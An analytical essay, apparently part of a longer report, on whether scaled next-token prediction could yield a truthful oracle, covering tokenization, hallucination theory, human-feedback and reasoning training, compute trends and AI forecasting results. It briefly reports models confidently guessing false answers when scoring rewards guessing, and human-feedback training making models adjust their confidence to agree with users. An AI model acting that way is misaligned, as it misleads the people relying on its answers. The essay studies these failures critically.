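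Extending the context window was a fairly small design change, and it removed GPT-3's limit on the number of examples in a prompt. Models still cannot reliably use everything in the window at once.

### Words without letters

GPT-3 receives a common word such as "objects" as one or two tokens, which are code numbers that don't show how the word is spelled. This helps explain why it could restore only 0.44% of words spelled backwards, such as "stcejbo". It restored 67.2% when Brown and colleagues instead kept the letters in order and put a random space or punctuation mark between them. These insertions probably forced the tokenizer to split the word into letters, which the model could then read individually.

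Models learn spelling from text, partly because some text spells words out. According to *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), LLaMA3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, correctly spelled 94.41% of the tokens tested, while Amber-6.7B, a model of similar size, spelled only 58.86% correctly. All the models tested were most accurate on the first letter of a token and became less accurate towards the end.

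Scale has removed much of the weakness on short strings. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on tasks of this kind. In the Qwen3.5 series, accuracy at giving the length of a string rose from 69.8% with 2 billion parameters to 88.0% with 9 billion and 95.8% with 27 billion. Most of the larger models were at least 90% accurate at detecting a letter, recognising a palindrome or picking the longest of several strings.

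Tokenization still affects how well the models judge a word's length. Without reasoning or examples, they gave the right length for 97.7% of English words that were a single token and 46.2% of those that took six or more. Words with more tokens are usually longer too, which must explain some of the drop. But where Larni and colleagues found a significant difference between English words and random strings, the random strings were nearly always easier. Random strings have fewer letters per token, so more of their spelling is visible to the models.

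Reasoning had mixed effects. It lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6%, and it helped another model on several tasks.

Current evidence on reversal itself is thinner. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) added information about each token's letters to its vector. This improved letter counting, but models with and without the change both scored zero at writing words backwards. Asked to reverse "wheat", they tended to spell it forwards, so knowing the letters was evidently not enough. A transcript in *The Imitation Game* (2025) shows the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 correctly reversing the last seven words of a long passage by working through the letters in writing, after many false starts. This single case suggests that writing out the steps can help a model reverse text when letter information in its vectors is not enough.

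A more thorough design change is to have the model read single characters or bytes instead of word pieces. Larni and colleagues note that such models are more robust on letter-level tasks, but most developers still use word pieces, which split a text into fewer units. The hardest task in their benchmark combines spelling with counting. The model must copy the characters between two numbered positions in a text of 200 to 500 words, which a short program can do without error. The best model got 6.75% right, and the Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters both got 0.5%.

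## Whether a predictor of human text can know and tell the truth

Even a network with unlimited depth, context and recall would have learned only to predict what people write. Two arguments against a GPT-3 oracle start from this fact. The first is that such a model can never know more than people do, at any size. The second is that it will repeat what people usually write, even when that is false. An oracle has to be more accurate than the best people and report what it believes to be true, so if either argument is sound, scaling up GPT-3 would not be enough to produce one.

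### The human ceiling

The argument that people set an upper limit has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training rewards the model only for matching text that people wrote.
2. A perfect model would therefore reproduce the probabilities of human text exactly.
3. Human text contains only what its authors know or believe.
4. So even a perfect model would know no more than people do.

The first two premises follow from the definition of the loss. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) points out that the third is weak. A scientist can run an experiment and write down what happened without having foreseen the result. A model that has read only the description of the method has to predict that result. To do this well, it would need to understand the subject better than the scientist did before the experiment. The same goes for a news story about an event that nobody expected.

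Yudkowsky also imagines a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves, such as 8,633, 89, 97. The writer of the list only had to multiply, but a model predicting each line has to work out the primes from their product, which is far harder when the primes are long. The example shows that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it, though he doesn't expect any GPT to factor the products of large primes.

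To predict which mistake a particular person will make in a calculation, a model may need to know both the right answer and that person's habits. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who reproduces a character's errors without being as prone to error herself.

Several readers accepted the conclusion but not all of the reasoning. Yudkowsky had called it a "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's task is harder than being a human. One reader replied that being a human has no fixed top score either, since a more intelligent person does it better. Another objected that little can be inferred from the lowest possible loss about the loss a real system will reach. A defender of the post answered that the argument concerns only the incentive: once a model predicts text as well as a person, further improvement still lowers its loss. On that reading the argument is sound, but it shows only that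 the training objective doesn't limit a model to human level, not that a larger GPT-3 would exceed that level.

The incentive can also be tiny, because a skill that few tokens require hardly changes the average loss. Suppose one token in a 300-token abstract indicates whether some brain activity rose or fell. If a model predicts that token correctly 80% of the time instead of 60%, and its confidence matches its accuracy in both cases, its loss on the abstract falls by less than 0.0006 nats per token.

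### People and models at the same task

Human ability does not limit how well a model can predict text, since models already do it better than people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people guessed the next token in passages from the web and saw the right answer after each guess. They averaged 29% correct over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 got 56% on the same collection of text, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

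People had some trouble with word pieces, and the gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens. In another experiment, they estimated human loss by asking people how likely one candidate token was compared with another. People did worse than the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters). That result is less reliable because it depends on people stating accurate probabilities under a scoring system that some of them found confusing.

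Gwern's figure for human prediction put people about level with GPT-3, but the direct comparison by Shlegeris and colleagues puts them far behind. Even GPT-2 predicted text better than people but wrote it worse, so superhuman prediction implies little about other abilities. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all of them. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have predicted better because they have more general knowledge, and could still be poor at planning.

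### Playing better than the teachers

Chess provides a cleaner test, because a player's rating measures skill on a single scale. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next character in records of online games. They limited the training games to players rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The training data included each game's moves and outcome, but not the board, rules or ratings.

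How well the models played depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how the program picks tokens. At a temperature of 1, it picks each token with the probability the model assigns it. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable one. At 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players.

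Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator can't beat its best teacher at a temperature of 1. If k players contribute equally to the training data in every position, the imitator plays each move like one of them picked at random. Its expected result R is therefore their average:

R = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k ≤ the largest of R₁, …, R_k

At a low temperature, the model favors the choice that is most common among the people it imitates. Suppose that in some position each player makes the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six bad moves, each 10% of the time. An imitator plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, but always plays it at a temperature near zero. Changing the temperature doesn't change the trained model, so GPT-3-style scaling allows it.

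The vote helps only if the players make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. In positions that occurred often, moves in the games by players rated up to 1500 were indeed less varied than those in the other two collections. The researchers stress that they found a way to average out errors but found no evidence of new ideas or abstract reasoning. A model can therefore outperform each of the people it learned from, but a vote cannot produce a move that hardly any of them considered.

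### Results and events that nobody had foreseen

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) directly tests the claim that a model could predict results that researchers had to discover. The study used 200 abstracts from articles published in 2023. Specialists wrote a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result. Language models and 171 neuroscientists then had to identify the original. The experimenters took a model's choice to be the version on which it had the lower average loss.

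The models averaged 81.4% accuracy and the neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Every model beat the human average. The human score rose to 66.2% when only answers from people in the top fifth for self-reported expertise on the item were counted.

Memorisation probably doesn't explain this. The models did no better on articles from early 2023 than on later ones, and a small model that Luo and colleagues trained from scratch on literature that excluded the test articles also beat the experts. The models were also doing more than noticing awkward wording in the altered sentences, because they did much worse when they saw only those sentences, without the background and methods.

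This is the best evidence here against a human ceiling, but it concerns a narrow skill. Choosing between two supplied results is easier than working out the result of a new experiment. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also excelled at the test, so success doesn't require reading a study as a scientist would. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones, which gives no reason to expect much improvement from further scaling.

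Predicting historical events is harder to test, because a model's training text may already describe them if it is recent. A few groups avoid this by training only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens published before 1931, using about a fifteenth of GPT-3's compute. They measured its loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from different decades. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

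The loss would be expected to rise for a model with no knowledge of the later period. The rise doesn't show how much the model could predict, since nobody measured how well people of 1930 would have done, and new words and names raise the loss, as new events do. Some later facts had leaked into the training text, including details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Even so, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the model calls a second world war unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads.

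Levine and colleagues found a little more promise in programming, which did not exist in its modern form in 1930. Given example Python programs, their models solved a few simple problems and slowly improved with scale. In the most striking solution, a model turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The other successes were also one-line programs or small changes to the examples.

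Better tests of foresight will need a suitable baseline. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked models about economic growth at dates after their training text ended. General expectations about dates and eras were enough for the models to score up to 0.64, where chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compiled 2,344 events to check whether their model knows its own period and is ignorant of what came later, not to measure foresight.

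### Repeating what most texts say

Suppose that a model did know more than people. The argument about truth says that it might still give their answers:

1. Training rewards the model for giving each answer the probability with which it appears in text.
2. On some questions, most texts give a false answer.
3. So a perfect model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one.
4. Scaling brings the model closer to this perfect predictor, and so not necessarily closer to the truth.

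If 70% of texts answer a question with a popular error and 30% answer it correctly, a model reaches the lowest possible average loss on the answer, 0.61 nats, by giving the error a probability of 70%. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 90% would have a loss of 1.64 nats, so training would push it back towards the error. A small model that has not learned the popular error may repeat it less often than a large one.

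The usual reply is that a prompt can ask for an expert's answer. Suppose that specialists write 10% of the texts and are right 90% of the time on questions of this kind. Other authors must then be right about 23% of the time, to make 30% overall. A few-shot prompt with correct answers to similar questions makes it more likely that the text comes from a specialist, and by Bayes' rule the perfect predictor adjusts as follows:

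| Correct examples in the prompt | Probability that a specialist is writing | Probability of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 43% |
| 2 | 62% | 65% |
| 3 | 86% | 81% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% |

Prompting nearly triples the share of right answers, but can't raise it above the specialists' 90%. A low temperature can, if the specialists make different mistakes. If one specialist in ten gets each question wrong, the right answer is the most probable one with two examples in the prompt, and a model at low temperature always gives it. But if all the specialists are wrong about the same tenth of the questions, the model repeats their error every time. Voting improved the chess models because their teachers' mistakes varied, whereas a popular misconception is a mistake that many people share.

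A researcher in language processing made a more general version of this point in a comment on Finnveden's extrapolation of GPT-3's scores, and argued that even an ideal language model may be far from ideal at a given task. Its few-shot answers still follow the statistics of its training text, and different text would make different answers ideal. The model can therefore score highly on a task only if the text contains regularities that lead to the right answers.

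In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced TruthfulQA, a test of how much models mimic human falsehoods. Further training on human feedback has since reduced the repetition of common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But both the test and the training need someone who knows that the popular answer is wrong, and an oracle should also be right when the people checking it are mistaken.

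### False answers from true text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that base models would still produce hallucinations, which they define as plausible falsehoods, even if every falsehood were removed from the training text. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

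Their proof compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are plausible false ones, picked at random. Any language model can take this test: it counts a statement as true if it gives the statement a probability above 1/F, where F is the number of plausible false statements. Let T be the number of true ones. The model can make two kinds of mistake:

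- It accepts a share a of the false statements. Each has a probability above 1/F, so together they have a probability of at least a, and the model writes one of them at least that often.
- It rejects a share b of the true text. If the model is calibrated, about the same share b of its own output consists of statements with a probability below 1/F. The T true statements can account for at most T/F of this, so the rest is false.

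The share of statements misjudged in the test is (a + b)/2, because half are true and half false. Adding the two cases gives

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − T/F − δ

where δ measures how far the model is from calibration. For birthdays, T/F is small, since each person has one true date and 364 false ones. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore often write false ones.

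Kalai and colleagues then apply this to facts that follow no pattern, which a model can know only by having read them. The singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, indicates how many such facts are missing from the text. If 200 of 1,000 randomly chosen birthday notices are for people who appear only once, about 20% of further notices will be for people who have not appeared at all. They prove that a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the singleton rate. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the exact formula gives an error rate of at least 18%, with 99% certainty. They also show that a calibrated model's error rate need not be much higher than 20%.

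The number of parameters doesn't appear in this bound. More text doesn't remove the problem because it brings in new rare facts, as with the reversal curse. The proof applies to any model that learns to match the probabilities of text, whether or not it is a transformer or predicts the next word. The bidirectional design that the commenter on hippke's post wanted would therefore not avoid these errors.

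The theorem is less discouraging for facts that follow a pattern, because a model can work out cases it has never read. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could produce, true or not. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was a correct discovery. The 2025 version separates true statements from false ones, but it still treats the unseen facts as arbitrary, so it doesn't show how well a model could infer new scientific results.

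The theorem also leaves room for language models that don't hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never makes an error, but it isn't calibrated in their sense, because ordinary text contains far fewer admissions of ignorance. Next-token training works against such behaviour because, if a model gave its more probable statements too much or too little probability overall, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss. Training therefore tends to remove the discrepancy, so a base model can avoid these errors only by departing from the objective that defines GPT-3-style scaling.

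A user can partly avoid the problem by looking at the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers instead of the answer it writes. A model that has never read someone's birthday should spread its probability over all 365 dates, and a program could turn that into "I don't know" without further training. This method doesn't help with popular errors, where the model gives a high probability to a single wrong answer.

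### Tests that reward guessing

Developers can train a base model to admit ignorance, but the tests they use to compare models discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gives partial credit for admitting ignorance, but sometimes less than it gives a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

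They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" zero, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure expects to lose a point by answering. With a target of 50%, it expects to gain 0.6. Testers could check whether a model answers and abstains correctly at different targets, without asking it to state its confidence as a number.

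Scoring that rewards guessing explains why false answers persist in commercial systems that have had further training. This includes systems with search engines, since the scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing. The explanation is less relevant to an unchanged GPT-3, which wasn't trained to improve test scores. Better scoring could encourage a model to withhold doubtful answers, but it wouldn't supply the missing facts.

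### Confidence before and after further training

An oracle's confidence has to match how often its answers are true. Kalai and colleagues' proof uses a different kind of calibration, which is how well the model's probabilities match the text. In the example of the popular error, the perfect predictor is calibrated about what people write but gives a false answer 70% confidence. The two kinds of calibration agree where most answers in the text are right, as in exam papers with an answer key.

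On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated as a base model and less so after the reinforcement learning that makes a model more useful as an assistant, according to OpenAI results that Kalai and colleagues reproduce. Next-token training penalises a model for overstating its confidence, whereas later training may reward it for other things. But choosing among four listed options is an easy case, and Brown and colleagues had warned that GPT-3's confidence was unreliable on unfamiliar input.

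The neuroscience test gives weaker evidence. All the models were right more often when the two versions of an abstract differed more in loss, so their confidence was informative. Luo and colleagues ranked the cases by this difference and checked whether accuracy rose with it. That shows which answers to trust more, but not whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

### Holding an answer and giving it

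A model can hold information that its written answers don't reveal. Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that models' internal states, and their replies when asked about their own knowledge, help predict whether an answer is correct. This supports the actress comparison, in which the network can represent a statement as false and still write it because a false statement fits the text it is continuing.

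The neuroscience test depended on this difference. Luo and colleagues compared the models' loss on the two versions instead of asking them which result was right, and they warn that asking in words may give less reliable judgments. Models trained further for conversation also did worse than their base models. The researchers suspect that this training interferes with scientific inference, though they tested only a few pairs of models.

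So the argument from popular errors shows only that a predictor's ordinary continuation may not state the truth, not that the predictor lacks it. Comparing the probabilities of possible answers can recover some of that information without retraining. However, the experimenters had written both possible results in advance and knew that one was correct. A scientist with a new question may have neither advantage. If the right answer isn't on the list, the comparison can only select whichever wrong answer the model rates most probable.

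## How much of the progress since GPT-3 came from scaling alone

Brown and colleagues forecast that prediction alone would reach its limits, even in a bidirectional model. Their reasons included GPT-3's lack of goals and of contact with the physical world, and its need for far more text than a person ever sees.

Another limitation was that the loss gives every token equal weight. In the sentence "The patient is allergic to penicillin", giving "is" too low a probability raises the loss as much as making the same mistake with "penicillin", although a doctor could understand the sentence without "is".

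The paper suggests three remedies: learning the objective from people, reinforcement learning, and adding other kinds of data, such as images. Developers adopted all three while also increasing scale, so the scores of current models reflect the combined effects of scale and these remedies.

### Learning the objective from people

To train on human feedback, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer. A second network learns to predict these preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers that this network rates highly. The rating applies to the whole answer, so one wrong word can spoil the rating if people care about that word.

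Training on human feedback had almost no effect on GPT-4's average exam results. For the multiple-choice parts of many exams, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports an average score of 73.7% before this training and 74.0% after it. Scores on some exams changed more, rising from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry olympiad and from 57.5% to 67.5% on the quantitative part of an American graduate admission test, but falling from 90.9% to 84.1% on the writing part of a college entrance exam. Some of these changes may be noise, since a single exam has few questions.

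This is good evidence that next-token training had already given GPT-4 most of the knowledge these exams test. But multiple-choice questions don't measure the main benefit of human feedback, which is that the model answers a question instead of continuing the text some other way. OpenAI found the two versions hard to compare on open-ended questions because the one trained with human feedback was better at following instructions.

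This training also made GPT-4's confidence less accurate. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds two likely causes in earlier research. Models trained on instructions are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. Human feedback can also make a model adjust its confidence to agree with the user, whether or not the user is right.

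### Adding images

GPT-3 could not process images. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 69.1% and GPT-4.5 scored 74.4% on MMMU, a test with questions about images. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports a score of 84.2% for GPT-5.

Brown and colleagues hoped that images would also give a system a better model of the world. The MMMU scores don't show whether training on pictures of kitchens helps a model answer a written question about cheese in a fridge. To find out, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training data included images, and compare them on text. Of the three remedies, there is therefore the least evidence that images make a model more like an oracle.

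### Rewarding correct solutions

In mathematics and programming, a computer can check an answer without human help. A model writes several solutions to each problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. Models trained this way usually write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was among the first large applications of the method.

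The gains can be large without more parameters or text. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition problems. Its accuracy rose from 10.2% to 28.3% on new problems from the same collection, and from 34.5% to 76.3% on MATH500, a different set of mathematics problems.

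Some of this gain came from learning to present an answer. Yue and colleagues gave the base model no worked examples, and it often produced badly formatted or meaningless text. A few-shot prompt, which GPT-3-style scaling allows, would probably have raised the base model's score.

### GPT-4.5 as a test of scale

OpenAI's clearest test of scaling without reasoning training was GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* estimates that the compute used for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, grew about a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. By these rough figures, GPT-4.5 used about a thousand times as much pretraining compute as GPT-3.

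GPT-4.5 differed from GPT-3 in more than scale. OpenAI also improved the architecture, used data derived from smaller models and trained GPT-4.5 on human feedback, but did not train it to reason at length before answering. The table compares it with GPT-4o, an earlier general model, and o3-mini, a reasoning model. All figures are percentages that OpenAI reported.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
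|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions), right | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| SimpleQA, false answers | 61.8 | 37.1 | 80.3 |

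GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, so scaling still worked. Its largest advantage over o3-mini, a reasoning model, was in recalling facts. A model cannot work out an obscure date by thinking longer, so it must have stored the date in its parameters. Competition mathematics needs few obscure facts and many correct steps, and o3-mini solved far more of the AIME problems, about 26 of 30 compared with about 11 for GPT-4.5.

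Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called GPT-4.5 proof that scaling could continue and said it performed as the company had expected, as reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* checks this independently by fitting a trend to eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, which have 1 to 405 billion parameters. It finds GPT-4.5 on or above the trend.

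The check favours GPT-4.5 in two ways. Meta trained the smallest of those models partly on the predictions of larger ones, which raises its score for the compute used and flattens the trend. GPT-4.5 also benefited from two years of improvements in methods after GPT-4, so, as with PaLM, its match with the trend may overstate how much the extra compute added.

GPT-4.5 was a commercial disappointment. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI said GPT-4.5 was expensive to run and not a replacement for GPT-4o.

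### Why GPT-5 took less compute

If each new GPT had kept using about 100 times the training compute of the last, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Yet GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, about twice GPT-4.5's score. A version with extended reasoning scored 88.4% on GPQA without tools, 17 points above GPT-4.5.

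Epoch AI attributes this to the returns on post-training. Developers had usually spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. From around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train needs only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

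The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the test. Judging by the table, it would be much larger for competition mathematics, and there might be no saving for factual recall. The estimate also leaves out the experiments needed to develop the methods.

Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, although the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Some developers used more, but their models were not clearly better. The best models therefore improved mostly through better methods and data and, late in this period, through reasoning training.

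A commenter on LessWrong's *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that pretraining the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of what GPT-4.5 took. That is only ten times GPT-3's compute, and close to what Google used for PaLM in 2022. If the estimate is right, more pretraining compute cannot explain why DeepSeek-R1 reasons so much better than PaLM. DeepSeek-R1 did train on about 15 trillion tokens, fifty times as many as GPT-3, so some of the improvement came from scaling up the training data, which OpenAI had neglected with GPT-3.

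Epoch AI expected the growth in training compute to resume with GPT-6. It cites an estimate that developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would soon use as much compute as pretraining, and tripling it would then add substantially to the total. The leading laboratories have not published the pretraining compute of their 2026 models, so outsiders can't tell how much those models depend on larger pretraining runs.

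### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Comparing scaling with reasoning training assumes that they contribute different things. If reinforcement learning only brings out what a base model can already do, pretraining accounts for more of the progress, and a much larger GPT-3 might contain most of the abilities people admire in reasoning models.

Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem that it solves with probability p on each attempt,

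pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 measures how often a user would get a correct solution from a single answer. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, so pass@256 measures whether the model can reach a solution at all. The table shows both measures for Qwen2.5-7B during training, on new problems from the training collection and on MATH500.

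| Training steps | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Reinforcement learning made single answers much better, but slightly reduced the share of problems the model could solve at least once in repeated attempts. Six training algorithms gave similar results, and Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures. On AIME 2024, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once. The base model solved those 19 and four others.

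When the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, they found at least one with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, so luck does not explain the base models' results. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did enable it to solve problems that it had failed to solve even with many attempts. Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning rarely finds anything new because the model learns only from its own attempts, and those that stray far from what the base model would write are mostly nonsense and earn no reward.

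Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object that a fall in pass@256 can hide new abilities. Training usually gives the model eight attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds, the model's estimated chance of success per attempt is one in eight, and its pass@256 is already 1 to about fifteen decimal places. More training on that problem cannot raise the score, but it makes the model's solutions less varied, which can make it lose rare solutions to other problems.

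In their experiment, the trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This weakens the claim that reinforcement learning can never enable a model to solve new problems. However, failing 256 times doesn't show that the base model couldn't solve a problem. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each attempt fails all 256 about 77% of the time.

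Another obstacle comes from how the usual algorithm scores attempts. It compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem, so if every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by adding a few solutions from a stronger model before each round of reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Since the new solutions came from a teacher, the result fits Yue and colleagues' view as well as their critics'. (Chen and colleagues could train on all-failed problems because their reward penalises wrong solutions directly.)

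*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a more controlled experiment, in which the researchers chose the training data for each stage. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by up to 42% on tasks slightly harder than those in pretraining. It produced no such gain on tasks that pretraining had already covered, or on tasks far beyond it. This may explain why other experiments disagree.

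The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can build new chains of reasoning by getting better at individual steps. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each right 60% of the time. It solves the whole problem in about 0.004% of attempts, and its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is less than 1%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model solves the problem in 36% of attempts. A user would see this as a new ability, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time.

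Evidence from inside the networks is weaker. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose link to reasoning appears only during reinforcement learning, but these features might mainly help the model use abilities it already had more often.

Both sides can accept that pretraining largely determines what reinforcement learning can achieve. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model at different points in its pretraining and found that the base model's pass@k predicted its score afterwards. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the wider dispute unresolved. Most of the experiments in this section used models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models.

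A base model's high pass@256 is useful for an oracle only if someone or something can pick out the right attempt. A proof checker could do this for a scaled-up GPT-3's proofs, but a historian with 256 conflicting answers would have no such tool.

### Present systems against the oracle criteria

Progress in mathematics has been rapid. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 solved 36.7% of the 2024 AIME problems and that GPT-5, without tools, solved 94.6% of the 2025 problems. GPT-5's score owes much to reasoning training, so it is not a result of GPT-3-style scaling alone. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay on forecasting, notes that language models can now solve important open problems in mathematics, which exams don't test.

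Forecasting tests more of what an oracle needs. The questions cover many fields, nobody knows the answers in advance, and scoring rules penalise misplaced confidence. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. GPT-4.5, a model without reasoning training, came fairly close to superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, on ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasters. In October 2025 it scored 0.101, against their 0.081. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which cites these scores, notes that language models had by then overtaken the typical member of the public.

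By July 2026, the institute that runs ForecastBench thought AI systems were probably as good as skilled forecasters, according to Telling the Future. The piece, by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches and does not treat them as proof of equality.

The forecasting site Metaculus ran a more careful comparison from January to April 2026, which it describes in *FutureEval Spring Results*. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, answered the same 99 questions. On a yes-or-no question where the event happened, the bots' score against the professionals was

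100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

The bots' average score was −1.25, meaning they gave the actual outcome about 1% less probability, in relative terms, than the professionals did. The difference could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the score had been −20, or about 18% less probability. But professionals still took nine of the top ten places in the individual rankings.

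On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. One contest is a small sample, but together with the spring results it suggests the best systems now forecast about as well as the best people.

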